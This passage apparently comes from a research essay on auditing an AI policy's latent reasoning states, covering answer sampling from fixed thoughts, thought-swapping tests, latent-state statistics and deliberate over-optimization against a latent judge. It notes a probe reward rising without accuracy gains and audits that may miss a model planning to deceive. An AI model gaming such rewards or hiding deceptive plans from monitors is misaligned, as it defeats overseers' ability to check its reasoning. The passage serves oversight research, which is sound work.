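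A developer can still judge a hidden state by the answers it leads to. The developer holds one latent thought fixed, has the policy write many answers from it, and has people or a program grade them, much as Zhao and colleagues did to compute rewards. If none of 300 answers is bad, the 1% bound applies to that thought and that question. This test doesn't show whether the model reached a right answer for a bad reason, or what the same reasoning would lead to in another situation.

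Swapping thoughts between questions tests whether the thoughts affect the model's answers. If the answers stay the same, a reward for the thoughts trains something that has no effect on the answers. This test could have helped explain why Özeren and Assenmacher's probe reward rose while accuracy stayed flat.

An auditor can measure the distances, spread and norms of latent states without a decoder, but needs reference states to compare them with. Real videos can be encoded to provide real latents, but no collection of correct latent thoughts exists. The auditor can therefore only use the policy's own earlier states as a reference, and better reasoning might require moving away from those.

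Because developers can check so little directly, they also need to test the audit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand little about how well they work. A developer could deliberately over-optimize a policy against the latent judge on problems whose answers a program can check, and record which measurements change before accuracy falls. Those measurements would be the best candidates for auditing tasks without checkable answers. But a warning sign found on arithmetic may not appear when a model plans to deceive someone, and without labelled examples of such plans, the developer can't measure how often the audit would miss them.
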